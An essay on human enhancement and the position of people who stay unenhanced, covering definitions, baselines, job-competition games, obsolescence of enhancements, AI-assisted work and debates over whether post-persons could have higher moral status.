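# Human enhancement and the claims of people who stay unenhanced

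## What counts as enhancement, and what people are compared with

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise abilities that illness or injury has not damaged. The usual candidates are drugs that sharpen attention, genetic changes to embryos, brain implants, and AI systems that do part of a person's thinking. Much of the debate is about whether these changes would be safe, fair or good for the people who adopt them. But some people will refuse an enhancement, be unable to get it, or be too old for it when it arrives. If others pull ahead, these people may lose work, influence or standing, or shrink in number, which is called displacement. It remains unsettled whether a society may protect them from displacement, whose values should decide this, and how protecting them differs from forbidding other people to change.

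In a hypothetical case, two botanists, Ruth and Hanna, have spent fifteen years identifying dried plants for the same herbarium. Hanna accepts an implant that gives her near-perfect recall of every specimen she has ever seen. Ruth declines it. Within a year, Hanna identifies as many plants in a morning as Ruth does in a month. Hanna's interests also change, though more slowly. She used to love odd specimens and the long walks it took to find them. Now both bore her, and she is absorbed by patterns across a whole continent's flora, which Ruth can't follow even when Hanna explains them. Hanna has no regrets, and by her present standards her interests have improved.

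The philosopher Nicholas Agar describes a domestic version of this case, which Davies (2017) discusses in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*. A woman undergoes a powerful cognitive enhancement, her partner does not, and she loses her enthusiasm for the interests that held them together. Agar doubts that enhancing both partners would help, since their new interests might diverge. Davies finds these predictions too pessimistic but thinks the concern has some merit.

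Someone might want to protect Ruth's welfare, the continued existence of an unenhanced group, or that group's values, and a policy that secures one of these can easily fail to secure the others. Ruth's welfare includes her job, her pay and her say in how the herbarium runs, and a good pension and a seat on the board might secure all that. But suppose every recruit after Ruth takes the implant. In forty years there are no unenhanced botanists left, though nobody has harmed Ruth or anyone like her. A person who still minds that outcome cares about the group's existence as well as how its members fare. The group's values can also survive or disappear independently of the group. Patient attention to one plant, for example, could die out among unenhanced botanists who copy Hanna's standards, or live on among enhanced botanists who choose to keep it up.

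### Treatment and enhancement

Hanna's implant is an easy case of enhancement because nothing was wrong with her memory. It fits the working definition in *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), where enhancement, also called "augmentation", is a technological intervention that raises a capacity that disease, injury or other impairment has not lowered. The increase may fall within the normal human range or beyond it.

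Gyngell and Selgelid (2016), in *Human Enhancement*, count seven competing accounts of enhancement in the literature. Some writers equate enhancement with improvement, which, as Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) points out, biases the debate in favour of enhancement, because hardly anyone objects to improving people. Agar tries to stay neutral by defining enhancement as the use of technology to move capacities beyond what is normal for human beings. This definition is too broad, because it would include a drug that allowed people to gain weight far past the human norm. Limiting it to a list of capacities that includes intelligence and stamina but not weight gain would solve that problem, but it reintroduces a value judgement. Blackford's wording partly shares this difficulty.

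Defining enhancement as raised capacity does have the advantage of leaving open whether an enhancement is good for the person. The "welfarist" definition that Savulescu, Sandberg and Kahane set out in *Well-being and enhancement* settles that question in advance, because it counts as an enhancement any state of a person's biology or psychology that raises the chance of leading a good life. Under their definition, nobody could sensibly ask whether Hanna's enhancement was good for her. Keeping the question open avoids a confusion that Hofmann (2017) complains about in *Limits to human enhancement*, where people in this debate keep mistaking "more" for "better".

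Distinguishing enhancement from medical treatment is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) points out that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle counts as treatment after an injury but as enhancement when done to prepare for a race. The distinction therefore has to be between uses, and attempts to draw it have mostly relied on what the medical profession accepts, normal functioning for the species, or diagnosable disease.

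None of these tests reliably separates treatment from enhancement. The professions keep taking on new problems as medical ones, so a test based on what they customarily treat excludes very little. If the test is normal functioning, a powered wheelchair should perhaps go no farther than a person could walk before tiring, and a champion whose injury reduces her to average ability has no claim to treatment. The disease test clearly classifies growth hormone as treatment for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a child who doesn't, but people can easily define new diseases.

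Vaccines best illustrate the problem with the disease test. They give people who are not ill a resistance their bodies did not have. Döbler and Carbon (2021), in *Vaccination against SARS-CoV-2*, conclude that vaccination fits many standard definitions of enhancement, but when they asked 67 people, it came out as neither a clear example nor a poor one. A defender of the disease test can reply that a vaccine targets a disease. But by that reasoning, a genetic "vaccine" that left its recipients with muscles more resistant to damage than any normal person's would not be enhancement either.

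Ageing is also hard to classify. Blackford notes that an engineer might well call the body's decline a disease and its reversal a therapy, a view that is gaining ground among biomedical researchers. Yet most people in the enhancement debate treat a greatly extended lifespan as a clear example of enhancement, and Blackford, with some reservations, does the same.

David Resnik thinks the line between therapy and enhancement matters very little. Anomaly and Johnson, in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement*, report his argument that if normal means healthy, then crooked teeth are healthy and Einstein's intelligence was a disease. Norman Daniels answers that the line, though blurred, is clear enough to help a public health system decide what to pay for first. Daniels seems right about budgets, but the line hardly matters for Ruth. Her position would be the same if Hanna had received her implant for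 early memory loss and come out of it far sharper than before. Such devices are likely to arrive this way, since most tools with enhancing uses will enter the market as therapies and reach healthy people later.

Methods of enhancement differ in who chooses them and how easily they can be reversed. Drugs act on memory, mood or attention, and their effects mostly wear off. Genetic methods include testing embryos after in vitro fertilisation and choosing among them, and editing genes directly with tools such as CRISPR. With these methods, parents decide for a child, and edits to an embryo can pass to later generations. Implants include brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that record from or stimulate the nervous system and exchange signals with a computer. AI integration is the continuous use of an AI system as part of a person's thinking, with or without an implant. The bioethics literature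 usually limits "enhancement" to changes in bodies and brains, which excludes external tools. That is a reasonable way to divide up the subject but a poor guide to displacement, because Ruth falls just as far behind whether Hanna's device is implanted or sits on the desk.

### Three baselines

Calling someone enhanced means comparing them with a baseline, and writers disagree about which one to use. Cherry and Fan (2026) observe in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity* that some authors use a "normal" human baseline, that others use the individual's own native capacities, and that the literature is far from a consensus. A third baseline is the current population, including any enhancements people already have.

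The choice of baseline changes who counts as unenhanced. Suppose people without any technology score between 60 and 140 on a memory test, but devices are now so common that the average score is 180. The table applies each baseline to three invented people.

| Person | Species-typical range (60–140) | Own earlier self | Current population (average 180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman whose implant took her from 90 to 130 | Unenhanced | Enhanced | Unenhanced |
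| Man who has always scored 110, with no device | Unenhanced | Unenhanced | Unenhanced |
| Youth with edited genes who has always scored 170 | Enhanced | Unenhanced | Unenhanced |

The youth is hard to classify. His memory is beyond anything in human history, but he has no earlier self to exceed, and he is slightly below average for his own time. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan 2023) proposes that society should keep every new enhancement modest relative to the recipient's own baseline, take that baseline from the age of two or later, and make some of the changes before birth or in early childhood. Under those rules a person could, like the youth, live far outside the old human range without ever going through a large change.

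Real devices raise the same problem. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* points out that a person with a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve electrically, hears much better than other people with hearing impairments but may still hear less well than the average person. According to *Qualitative assessment of patients' attitudes and expectations toward BCIs*, whether the implant is a therapy depends on whether one regards deafness as a deficit.

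The population baseline also changes over time. Brennan remarks that education, diet and caffeine are enhancements so old that they have become part of the norm, so nobody alive is unenhanced in an absolute sense. In the workable, relative sense, an unenhanced person is someone who lacks the particular enhancement in question, whether by choice, for lack of access or because they were born earlier. For displacement, the relevant baseline is usually the current population. An employer compares Ruth with the other applicants, so a memory that is excellent by the standards of the species doesn't help her if theirs are better.

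### Moderate and radical enhancement

Agar bases his position on a difference of degree between moderate and radical enhancement. In the wording that Blackford quotes, moderate enhancement raises important human traits to a level "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", and radical enhancement raises them far beyond that. Agar's examples of the current limits are Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997. Genetic modification that made someone as capable as today's elite athletes would be moderate. *Truly Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Agar's 2014 book of the same name, gives examples of radical enhancement: running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, and having an intellect a thousand times faster and more creative than any that now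 exists. Agar welcomes much moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, mainly because it would cut people off from what they now value.

The line between moderate and radical enhancement is vague, as Agar admits. Blackford suggests that a drug-assisted 100 metres in 9.2 seconds could count as either, while running like a cheetah would clearly be radical. The word "currently" in the definition is a bigger problem. The reviewer objects that computers have already extended human intellectual powers far beyond what was possible at the end of the eighteenth century, and asks whether a critic of that time could justifiably have condemned this in advance. Brennan bases a programme on the same feature, in which a society enhances itself moderately, waits until the new range is the norm, and repeats the process until the result is radical by the standards of the unenhanced.

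So the distinction is more useful for describing how far a person's abilities depart from those humans have now than for judging what happens to people who stay unenhanced. Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Normal Human Variation*, argue that enhancement within the normal human range could still have a radical impact on human life. A colleague whose memory only matched the best any human has ever had would still threaten Ruth's job.

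### Bernal's prediction and its return

The fear that humanity might divide in this way is nearly a century old. In 1929 the British physicist J. D. Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, foresaw a conflict between "the humanizers and the mechanizers". He thought a split in the human race might resolve it, with one part perfecting ordinary human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". He thought the decisive step would be to build tools, which had so far stayed outside the body, into its tissue, and he imagined this going as far as a brain in a rigid cylinder with its nerves wired to instruments.

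Bernal based his case for a lasting split on a contrast with earlier elites. He argued that aristocracies had always fallen or seen their advantages spread to everybody because they differed only superficially from the many and were not moving further away. He thought altered bodies would create a real barrier, and a scientific elite that kept altering itself would keep widening the gap. He guessed that scientists and those who thought like them might make up about ten per cent of the world's population, and he gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He also acknowledged two obstacles. Science depended on the wider population for money, labour and new talent, and scientists felt part of humanity and would be shocked at the idea of abandoning it. He expected both obstacles to weaken with time, but offered little support for this beyond analogy and political speculation.

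On one view, he wrote, those who stayed as they were would be people "too stupid or too stubborn to change". He thought one planet might not have room for both types, and the better organised beings would then be obliged "in self-defense to reduce the numbers of the others" until these no longer seriously inconvenienced them. If the altered people had moved into space by then, the old humanity could keep the Earth as "a human zoo", managed so cleverly that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

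The zoo is an uncomfortable test for the three things at stake between Ruth and Hanna. Its inhabitants live well, their kind continues, and they keep their values. Bernal thought the prospect should please humanists. But the inhabitants have no say over their future, and they don't know that they have none. Whether that lowers their welfare depends on whether deception and powerlessness can harm people who never find out.

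For some decades after the Second World War, such ideas lived mainly in science fiction. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom 2005) connects this to eugenics. American states forcibly sterilised about 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963, and the Nazi murders discredited the eugenics movement. Discussion resumed around 2000. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, founded a world association in 1998. In 2000, Allen Buchanan and three colleagues published *From Chance to Choice*, on what genetic engineering would mean for justice and equal opportunity, and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up research in genetics, nanotechnology and AI because of the dangers. Opponents of enhancement (Bostrom calls them bioconservatives), including Francis Fukuyama and George Annas, began to call for national or international bans.

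Bernal had feared a division between people willing to change and people who were not, but by then newer writers worried more about a division based on money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the resulting terms, a "genobility" above an underprivileged "genpoor". Public subsidy could narrow a gap caused by price, but it would not help Ruth, who could have had the implant and said no.

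## How unenhanced people could be displaced

Refusing the implant does Ruth no harm as long as nobody compares her with Hanna, since her memory works as well as it ever did. But suppose the herbarium needs a new head curator. Only one person can have the post, and Ruth can get it only by being the better candidate. A post like this is a positional good, which means its value to the holder depends on having more of it than other people. Anomaly and Johnson contrast positional goods with "all-purpose" goods such as a healthy heart, which benefits its owner however healthy other hearts are. Height is their example of a positional trait. When a few parents pay to make their children taller, other children become relatively short. When all parents pay, the ranking hardly changes, but they have all spent the money.

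### Competition for a single job

Suppose two equally able people apply for a job worth 10 to whoever gets it. An enhancement costs 3 and guarantees that its user beats an unenhanced rival. If neither applicant enhances, each has an even chance of getting the job and can expect 5. If only one enhances, that person gets the job and gains 7 after paying for the enhancement, while the other gets 0. If both enhance, each again has an even chance but has paid 3, so each can expect 2.

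Each applicant does better by enhancing, whatever the other does. Enhancing raises an applicant's payoff from 5 to 7 if the rival is unenhanced, and from 0 to 2 if the rival is enhanced. So both enhance and get 2, though both would have got 5 if the enhancement did not exist. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Lowering the price of enhancement, the usual answer to the fear that only the rich will benefit, doesn't solve the problem for someone who refuses it. At a cost of 6, neither applicant would enhance, because even against an unenhanced rival they would expect 4 instead of 5. Once the cost drops below 5, both have reason to enhance, and further price cuts help those who do. At a cost of 0.1, two enhanced applicants would expect 4.9 each, almost what they had at the start, while anyone who abstained against an enhanced rival would still get 0. Cheap enhancement would therefore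 remove nearly all the waste without reducing Ruth's loss.

Few real enhancements would be purely positional, however. Hanna's memory wins her the curatorship, but it also helps her identify more plants. So suppose each enhanced person also gains 4 from being more productive, whether or not they get the job. Any gain above the cost of 3 would give the same pattern.

| Who enhances | Purely positional enhancement | With a productivity gain of 4 |
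|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| One | 7 and 0 | 11 and 0 |
| Both | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 |

The dilemma has gone, because two enhanced applicants now expect 6 each and a ban would return them to 5. An applicant who abstains while the other enhances still gets nothing. So enhancement can displace people even when it isn't a wasteful race, and showing that an enhancement benefits society doesn't show that it leaves people like Ruth unharmed. When only one person enhances, the total is 11 instead of 10, so the winner could compensate the abstainer with 5 and still keep 6, though nothing in the game makes the winner do so.

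The game overstates Ruth's loss, because a real labour market has more than one job and she would probably slide to a worse post instead of falling to zero. It also leaves out whatever she values about staying as she is. If that is worth 3 to her, she starts with 8 (5 for an even chance of the job, plus the 3) and ends with 3 once her rival enhances. She would get only 2 by enhancing too, so she refuses. Her refusal is a real choice, but she is still much worse off than she was before anybody could enhance.

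### Enhancements that go out of date

In this game a person who enhances is safe, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks the safety would often be brief. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow 2015) describes an "enhanced rat race" in which every group of enhanced people soon loses ground to the next.

His argument assumes that enhancements improve about as fast as consumer electronics. A leading enhancement looks clunky after five years, and after ten it may have stopped working because nobody maintains the systems it needs. A user could replace an exoskeleton or switch to a better drug, but an embryo gets only one set of edits. Neural implants may work well only if surgeons fit them while the brain is young enough to learn their signals, and surgery can leave scar tissue that rules out a later model. Many people couldn't afford a second round of enhancement. Public funding would have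 to re-equip the whole population every few years.

Sparrow expects this to shorten the time people spend near the peak of their powers, relative to others, from perhaps twenty or thirty years to two or three. In the enhanced rat race, people would peak in their early twenties and then spend decades competing with younger people who can do things they will never be able to do. Some might even fall behind people like Ruth, who never enhanced but can read. Sparrow imagines someone who never learned to read because an implant gave direct access to the internet, and whose implant fails after the manufacturer goes out of business.

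He adds that people can also suffer from how they feel about their position. Someone who would have gained ten more years of life by waiting one more year for treatment may always regret not waiting. People would find it hard not to envy the young in a society that keeps telling its members to exceed their limits.

People in Sparrow's rat race needn't care about rank, unlike the parents who buy height. Someone who wanted a better memory only for the pleasure of remembering would still lose jobs to the next cohort. Each person has good reason to take the enhancement on offer, but may also have good reason to wish that nobody could. Sparrow concludes that a majority might be justified in restricting enhancements that cannot be updated, though he doesn't single out any particular one.

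Sparrow's later article *Yesterday's Child* (2019) applies the argument to editing the genes of embryos. Children conceived in 2035 would have better edits than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 better ones still. Employers would compete for each cohort for a few years and then lose interest. Workers in fast-moving industries already face something similar when their skills become outdated, but they can learn new skills, whereas people could not update the edits made to them as embryos. Sparrow also thinks that ranking generations like successive models of a product would change what people take a human being to be.

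He writes that once enhancement begins, "the genomes of unenhanced persons will become obsolete" too. The word "obsolete" is less apt here, because elsewhere in the article he describes obsolete genes as ones that somebody once inserted because they were the best available, and nobody inserted Ruth's. But an employer won't care about that difference, and each new cohort will surpass her by a wider margin than the last.

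The published replies dispute different parts of the argument. Schaefer's commentary, *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement*, rejects the assumption about speed, arguing that a new and demonstrably better version every five years is very unlikely. Intelligence and longevity depend on thousands of genetic interactions as well as on the environment, so a large improvement would mean editing many genes at once. Researchers wouldn't know whether the edits had worked until the children grew up. Edits also involve trade-offs. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. The edit was meant to protect them against HIV, but the same change may make people more vulnerable to West Nile virus. Such trade-offs would make it hard for society to rank cohorts on a single scale.

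This is a strong reply on embryo editing, and Sparrow himself doubts that progress will be fast. He took that assumption from enthusiasts to see what followed from it. But the reply has little bearing on enhancements that work immediately in adults. If Hanna's device is an AI system on her desk, its maker can improve it several times a year and she can judge the result the same afternoon. She can also replace it, so she avoids the rat race. Updates protect people who use the technology, but Ruth falls further behind with each one.

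In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu accepts that obsolescence may be a problem but objects to forbidding enhancement to prevent it. He imagines that his parents could have edited his genes so that he lived to 160, but a government forbade it because children edited ten years later would live to 320. He would be furious at losing eighty good years just so that he wouldn't see others live longer. He thinks envy drives much of the worry about obsolescence, and that societies should address the envy. He also quotes a commentary by Riddle and Butler, who argue that a person's traits may become obsolete for some purpose but a person cannot, since people don't exist to serve outside purposes.

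Savulescu's argument is easiest to make for longevity, because one person's extra decades take relatively little from anyone else. But when people compete for a job, the loser goes without it whether or not anyone feels envy. Riddle and Butler are right that Ruth isn't a product, but whoever hires for the herbarium can agree with them and still choose someone else. Savulescu's better point is that law and policy determine how much a person loses by having inferior traits. He reports that Frank and Klincewicz, two of the other commentators, argue for legal and economic measures to secure equal treatment.

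### Who sets the terms of cooperation

In the cases so far, unenhanced people lose because others outperform them at the same task. They can also lose because the task changes. Suppose the enhanced botanists stop labelling specimens because they remember where everything is, labelling takes time, and the money saved pays for an extra expedition each year. Ruth can still identify plants as well as before, but she can't find the specimens without labels, so she has become disabled in that workplace without any change in her body or mind.

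Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler make a general form of this argument in *From Chance to Choice*. Arneson sets it out before criticising it in *Is Moral Theory Perplexed by New Genetic Technology?* (2002). The argument is that whether a trait makes someone disabled depends on how well it fits the forms of cooperation around them. People create these forms and can change them. The most important is the dominant scheme, the set of entry requirements for taking a full part in the economy, government and education. Any dominant scheme includes some people and may exclude others, so whoever sets its terms decides who counts as disabled.

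Buchanan and his colleagues see legitimate interests on both sides. People at the margins have an interest in participating fully, because equal standing comes with full participation. But everyone also has what the book calls a "maximizing interest" in joining the most productive and rewarding scheme in which they can take part effectively. Hanna and her colleagues act on that interest when they drop the labels, and they can do so without any ill will toward Ruth.

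Sparrow makes a similar point with the example that adults can't enjoy a game of bridge if they have to let a small child play. He uses it to argue against the hope that moral improvement would solve the problem. If technology made people more cooperative, they would gain most from cooperating with others like themselves. They would then have a moral reason to accept arrangements that left the less enhanced behind.

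The book leaves largely open how to balance the two interests, but it tentatively suggests that a society should first bring as many people as possible up to a good enough level of participation, and then give the maximizing interest more weight. Arneson rejects this. He argues that bringing some people up to the threshold would require enormous sacrifices, and that at some point a small benefit to them would mean giving up a huge one for everybody else. He also thinks any particular threshold would be arbitrary. He instead favors prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is, but never infinitely more.

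Arneson also doubts that a society ever makes one grand choice of scheme. It makes many small choices, which can differ. He thinks it might be right to use taxes and regulation to create paid work for people with severe intellectual disabilities, but wrong to gear all political debate to their level of comprehension. The herbarium could likewise keep its labels but let the enhanced botanists run their research meetings at full speed. This seems a better way to think about Ruth's case than asking whether the whole institution includes her. It is awkward for her, though, because the case for accommodating each unenhanced person weakens as their number falls. Labels cost about the same whether they serve forty unenhanced botanists or one, while the benefit that Arneson would weigh against that cost shrinks with every botanist who leaves or takes the implant.

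### How quickly the balance of numbers could change

A simple equation gives a sense of how quickly an enhanced minority could become a majority:

dx/dt = s·x(1−x)

Here x is the enhanced share of the population, t is time in years, and s is the yearly growth rate of the enhanced population minus that of the unenhanced population. The share changes slowly when either group is rare and fastest when the two are equal in size. The ratio of enhanced to unenhanced people, x/(1−x), grows by a factor of e^s each year. Starting from a 1% share, where the ratio is 1 to 99, enhanced people reach half the population in ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s.

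If enhanced people start as 1% of the population and have an annual growth advantage of 3% over unenhanced people, they reach half the population in about 153 years. With an advantage of 20%, they reach half in about 23 years. Growing from half the population to 99% takes the same time again.

These two rates would have to come from different processes. Suppose enhancement spreads only because enhanced people have more surviving children, who inherit it. A 3% annual advantage would then double the ratio of enhanced to unenhanced people in about 23 years, roughly one generation. That requires a large but possible difference in family size. A 20% advantage would multiply the ratio by nearly 150 in 25 years, which no difference in human births and deaths could do. A rate that high would have to come from people adopting the enhancement.

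Longer-lived enhanced people might even have fewer children than unenhanced people. In *The Case for Enhancing People* (The New Atlantis, 2011), the science writer Ronald Bailey cites a study of fertility across countries. Women had 5.5 children on average where life expectancy was below 50, and about 2.5 where it was between 60 and 70. These countries differ in much besides lifespan, so the figures don't show that longer lives cause smaller families. But if enhanced people did have fewer children, s would be negative counting births alone, and enhancement would spread only through converts.

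When a group shrinks by conversion, its members choose to leave it, but they may still wish they had not faced the choice. In the purely positional version of the job game, both applicants chose to enhance, though both would have preferred a world in which neither could. Employers can add to the pressure. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, consider a company that makes its staff wear headsets that read brain signals to track attention. They are not convinced that such a requirement must be wrong in itself, since companies already oblige staff to attend training, but they think it may threaten privacy or freedom of thought. A worker who needs the salary could easily count as an adopter in the equation without having wanted the device.

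The equation also assumes that every unenhanced person is equally open to change, so nearly everybody is enhanced in the long run. But some people will refuse. If a tenth of the population would never accept the enhancement, (0.9−x) replaces (1−x) and the enhanced share levels off at 90%. Bailey points to the Amish, who decide among themselves which technologies to adopt and have accepted modern medicine for the inherited diseases common in their communities. A group with its own farms, schools and customs can hold out where a single botanist among enhanced colleagues at a herbarium can't. The value of s is also unlikely to stay constant. Once the labels have gone, refusing the implant puts the remaining staff at a greater disadvantage than before, so they adopt it faster.

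### Benefits that reach people who abstain

Buchanan is much more optimistic than the argument about cooperative schemes might suggest. In passages that The New Atlantis quotes, he complains that the debate treats enhancements mainly as ways to compete with other people. He predicts that the enhancements that attract enough money to spread widely will be those that raise productivity. He also expects many to have network effects, meaning that each user gains more as others join, as with personal computers. He counts literacy and numeracy as earlier enhancements of this kind.

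People who never enhance would also get some of the benefit. Anomaly and Johnson cite Bostrom and Sandberg's argument that a cognitively enhanced minority would probably produce technological breakthroughs that helped everyone. For example, Ruth could take a medicine that an enhanced chemist discovered without getting an implant herself.

The job game can include this by giving the abstainer a benefit, b, from other people's enhancement. She then ends with b instead of 0, and because she had 5 before, she comes out ahead only if b is greater than 5. One enhanced rival is unlikely to do her that much good, but a million enhanced scientists and engineers might. Buchanan could therefore be right that most unenhanced people would end up healthier and richer than they are now. They would still have lost the contest for the curatorship and other positions of influence. Literacy had a similar double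 effect. A person who can't read benefits greatly from living among doctors and engineers who can, but still can't fill in a job application.

Sparrow doubts that the benefits would spread so evenly. He observes that in consumer electronics, the price of a given feature falls, but the price of the newest equipment stays roughly the same. Network effects may not extend from one generation of a technology to the next, and people who keep an old system can end up worse off because everybody else has left it. He grants that technical progress has made most of the world's population better off, but notes that wealthy Californians live about twice as long as poor people in sub-Saharan Africa and that Californians have not done much about it.

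Bailey goes further than Buchanan and calls worries about an "enhancement divide" largely illusory. He argues that the first enhancements will be pills and injections, which are easy to distribute to nearly everyone who wants them. He expects safe genetic engineering to arrive later and gradually, and mostly to give children advantages that other children already have by nature, so it should reduce inequality in the long run. He also rejects some critics' fear that enhanced people would inevitably enslave or kill the rest. In his view, political equality never depended on equal biology, and liberal institutions have increasingly restrained powerful groups from destroying weaker ones.

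Most of this responds to worries about price. It weakens the prediction of a rich genetic caste, at least for enhancements within the present human range, where one child can receive what another was born with. It does much less for people who decline. Bailey defends their right to decline, with the Amish as his model, but hardly considers how declining might disadvantage someone who lives and works among the enhanced. He does see another danger for them. If an enhancement made society much more productive, a government might come to see it the way it now sees literacy or vaccination, and be tempted to impose it. The success that Buchanan predicts could then leave people like Ruth with less freedom to refuse.

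### Trade with people who are better at everything

Even if enhanced people become better at every kind of work, they may still gain by employing others. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Suppose that in a day at a herbarium, Hanna can identify 400 plants or mount 20 specimens on paper sheets, while Ruth can identify 10 or mount 16. Hanna is better at both tasks, but she gives up 20 identifications for each sheet she mounts, while Ruth gives up less than one. If Ruth mounts 16 sheets, she saves Hanna four-fifths of a day, which is enough for 320 more identifications. That is far more than the 10 plants Ruth could identify herself, so the herbarium benefits from keeping her to mount specimens.

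The principle guarantees that Ruth's work has some value, but not that she can live on what it earns. The herbarium will pay her no more than it would cost to have the sheets mounted another way, and if a machine can do it for pennies, her wage falls to pennies. The case for employing her also depends on Hanna's time being scarce. As more people take the implant, the herbarium can hire another worker like Hanna, and if it has only one spare desk, it will gain far more by giving it to that worker than to Ruth. (AI systems that could replace both women are a separate threat.) Working with Ruth also takes extra effort, such as keeping the labels and explaining things slowly, and if that effort outweighs what she contributes, the gain from trade disappears.

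Ruth might be unhappy with the result even if comparative advantage keeps her employed. She was an expert botanist for fifteen years, and now she glues plants to paper on Hanna's instructions. She still has an income, but she has lost the work she chose and most of her say in how the herbarium runs.

### Who gains when workers use AI

Workers can already get a form of Hanna's advantage without surgery by using AI assistance. Erler and Müller class it as "intellectual augmentation", which includes tools that improve people's decisions without altering their brains. They warn that such tools could deepen existing inequalities if some people can't afford them or have no school or employer to provide them. Even with equal access, some people would use digital tools better than others, though training can partly correct this. Some brains may also be better suited than others to devices that read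 brain signals.

AI assistance can narrow or widen the gaps between workers, depending on which workers one compares and how the assistant helps them. Suppose a novice botanist identifies 4 plants an hour and an expert identifies 10. If an assistant mainly supplies knowledge the expert already has, it might raise the novice to 7 and the expert to 11, shrinking the gap from 6 to 4. If it instead multiplies each user's skill, say by 1.5, they reach 6 and 15, and the gap grows to 9.

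In both cases, an unassisted novice stays at 4 plants an hour and an unassisted expert at 10, so each falls behind assisted workers with the same experience. The levelling assistant also halves the expert's lead over beginners, from 6 plants an hour to 3, so Ruth's fifteen years of experience would be worth less to an employer even if she were the best unassisted botanist in the building. A trial that gives every worker the same assistant can therefore show that inequality fell without measuring how people who refuse it would fare. To measure that, researchers would have to follow workers who abstain and workers who don't in the same labour market, and record their pay and promotion as well as their output.

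One possible effect would help Ruth. Erler and Müller discuss the fear that people who hand their reasoning over to AI advisers will lose the ability to reason for themselves. They think this depends on the adviser's design, since one that questions its user may strengthen a skill that one with ready-made answers would weaken. If Hanna did get worse at identifying plants herself, a botanist who could still work unaided would be valuable whenever the system failed or someone needed to check its answers. A herbarium might well keep one or two such botanists, though probably not a whole staff of them.

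## Whether enhanced people could have stronger moral claims

Ruth could lose the curatorship to Hanna without anybody thinking that Ruth mattered less. Her health and her life would still count for as much as Hanna's, even if she were less useful to the herbarium. Some philosophers think a great enough enhancement could also give people stronger moral claims than the unenhanced, so that an institution would be right to put the enhanced first.

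Francis Fukuyama raised an early version of this worry in his 2002 book *Our Posthuman Future*. He held that equal rights rest on a nature all humans share despite differences in talent, looks and wealth. If technology altered that nature in some people, nobody could be sure what rights those people would claim or leave to others. Agar writes in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Fukuyama also fears posthumans might enslave humans. That would plainly be wrong, and laws and institutions might prevent it, as Bailey expects. But they would help Ruth much less if enhanced people really were entitled to more than she is.

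Moral status is the degree to which others must respect a being's interests or rights for its own sake. Most people think that a person has a higher moral status than a dog, and that a rock has none. A post-person is a hypothetical being whose status is higher than a person's. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, sets out the objection to enhancement that several writers have based on this idea:

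1. Enhancing people's mental capacities could create beings with a higher moral status than persons have.
2. The existence of such beings would harm unenhanced people, perhaps by making it permissible to harm them in more situations.
3. So there is a moral objection to pursuing enhancement without restraint.

The second premise could be true even if nobody ever injured Ruth. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* calls this kind of harm a "metaharm" because it is an increase in the harm that others may rightly do to her. A homeowner whose house loses its legal protection against demolition is worse off in a similar way, even before anyone tries to demolish it.

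The objection applies to people enhanced far beyond the human range in the capacities that make someone a person. It doesn't apply to Hanna as she is now, because perfect recall of dried plants doesn't give anyone a higher moral status.

### A threshold that all persons pass

Moral status might depend on passing a threshold, as in a driving test, where someone who barely passes may use the same roads as someone with full marks. Or it might grow with every addition, as wealth does in Agar's example. Suppose the ability to reason about what to do had a score, with a sheep at 5, Ruth at 100, an outstanding judge at 140 and a radically enhanced person at 2,000. If there is a single threshold at 50, Ruth, the judge and the enhanced person are moral equals. If status rises with the score, the enhanced person ranks far above Ruth, but the judge also ranks above her, which hardly anyone accepts.

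Allen Buchanan defended the threshold in a 2009 article that Agar quotes at length. Buchanan bases the status of persons on the capacity to act for reasons (practical rationality) and the capacity to hold others accountable and answer to them. Anyone with these capacities has that status, however well they use them. If technology improved the capacities further, he thinks the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". He admits that failing to imagine a higher threshold doesn't prove it impossible, but until somebody describes what one would be like, he finds the claim that it exists unconvincing.

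Ordinary moral judgement counts against the idea that enhanced people would have stronger moral claims. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people whose moods swing widely feel more joy and more misery than placid people, yet nobody concludes that they deserve more consideration. The same goes for people who are unusually rational or creative. For each of these traits, there is plausibly a level that is enough for full moral status.

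Any such level can be criticized as arbitrary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* describes the problem as explaining why a being with just enough of some property should have a status that a being with slightly less of it lacks. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that a threshold makes a momentous difference in status depend on an insignificant factual difference. The philosopher Jeff McMahan has proposed an intermediate status to make the change less abrupt, but Ebert argues that this doesn't solve the problem. He tentatively suggests basing equality on the capacity for conscious experience, which a being either has or lacks. That would make Ruth the equal of any post-person, but it would also give a dog the same status as both.

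McMahan (2008), in *Challenges to Human Equality*, raises a further difficulty with thresholds, which he divides into a "separation problem" and an "equality problem". Solving the separation problem requires finding a morally important difference between all human beings and all other animals. If that difference is a psychological capacity, some human beings will fall below the threshold, because they were born with cognitive capacities no higher than those of some animals and have no potential to develop higher ones. Some animals may also be above it.

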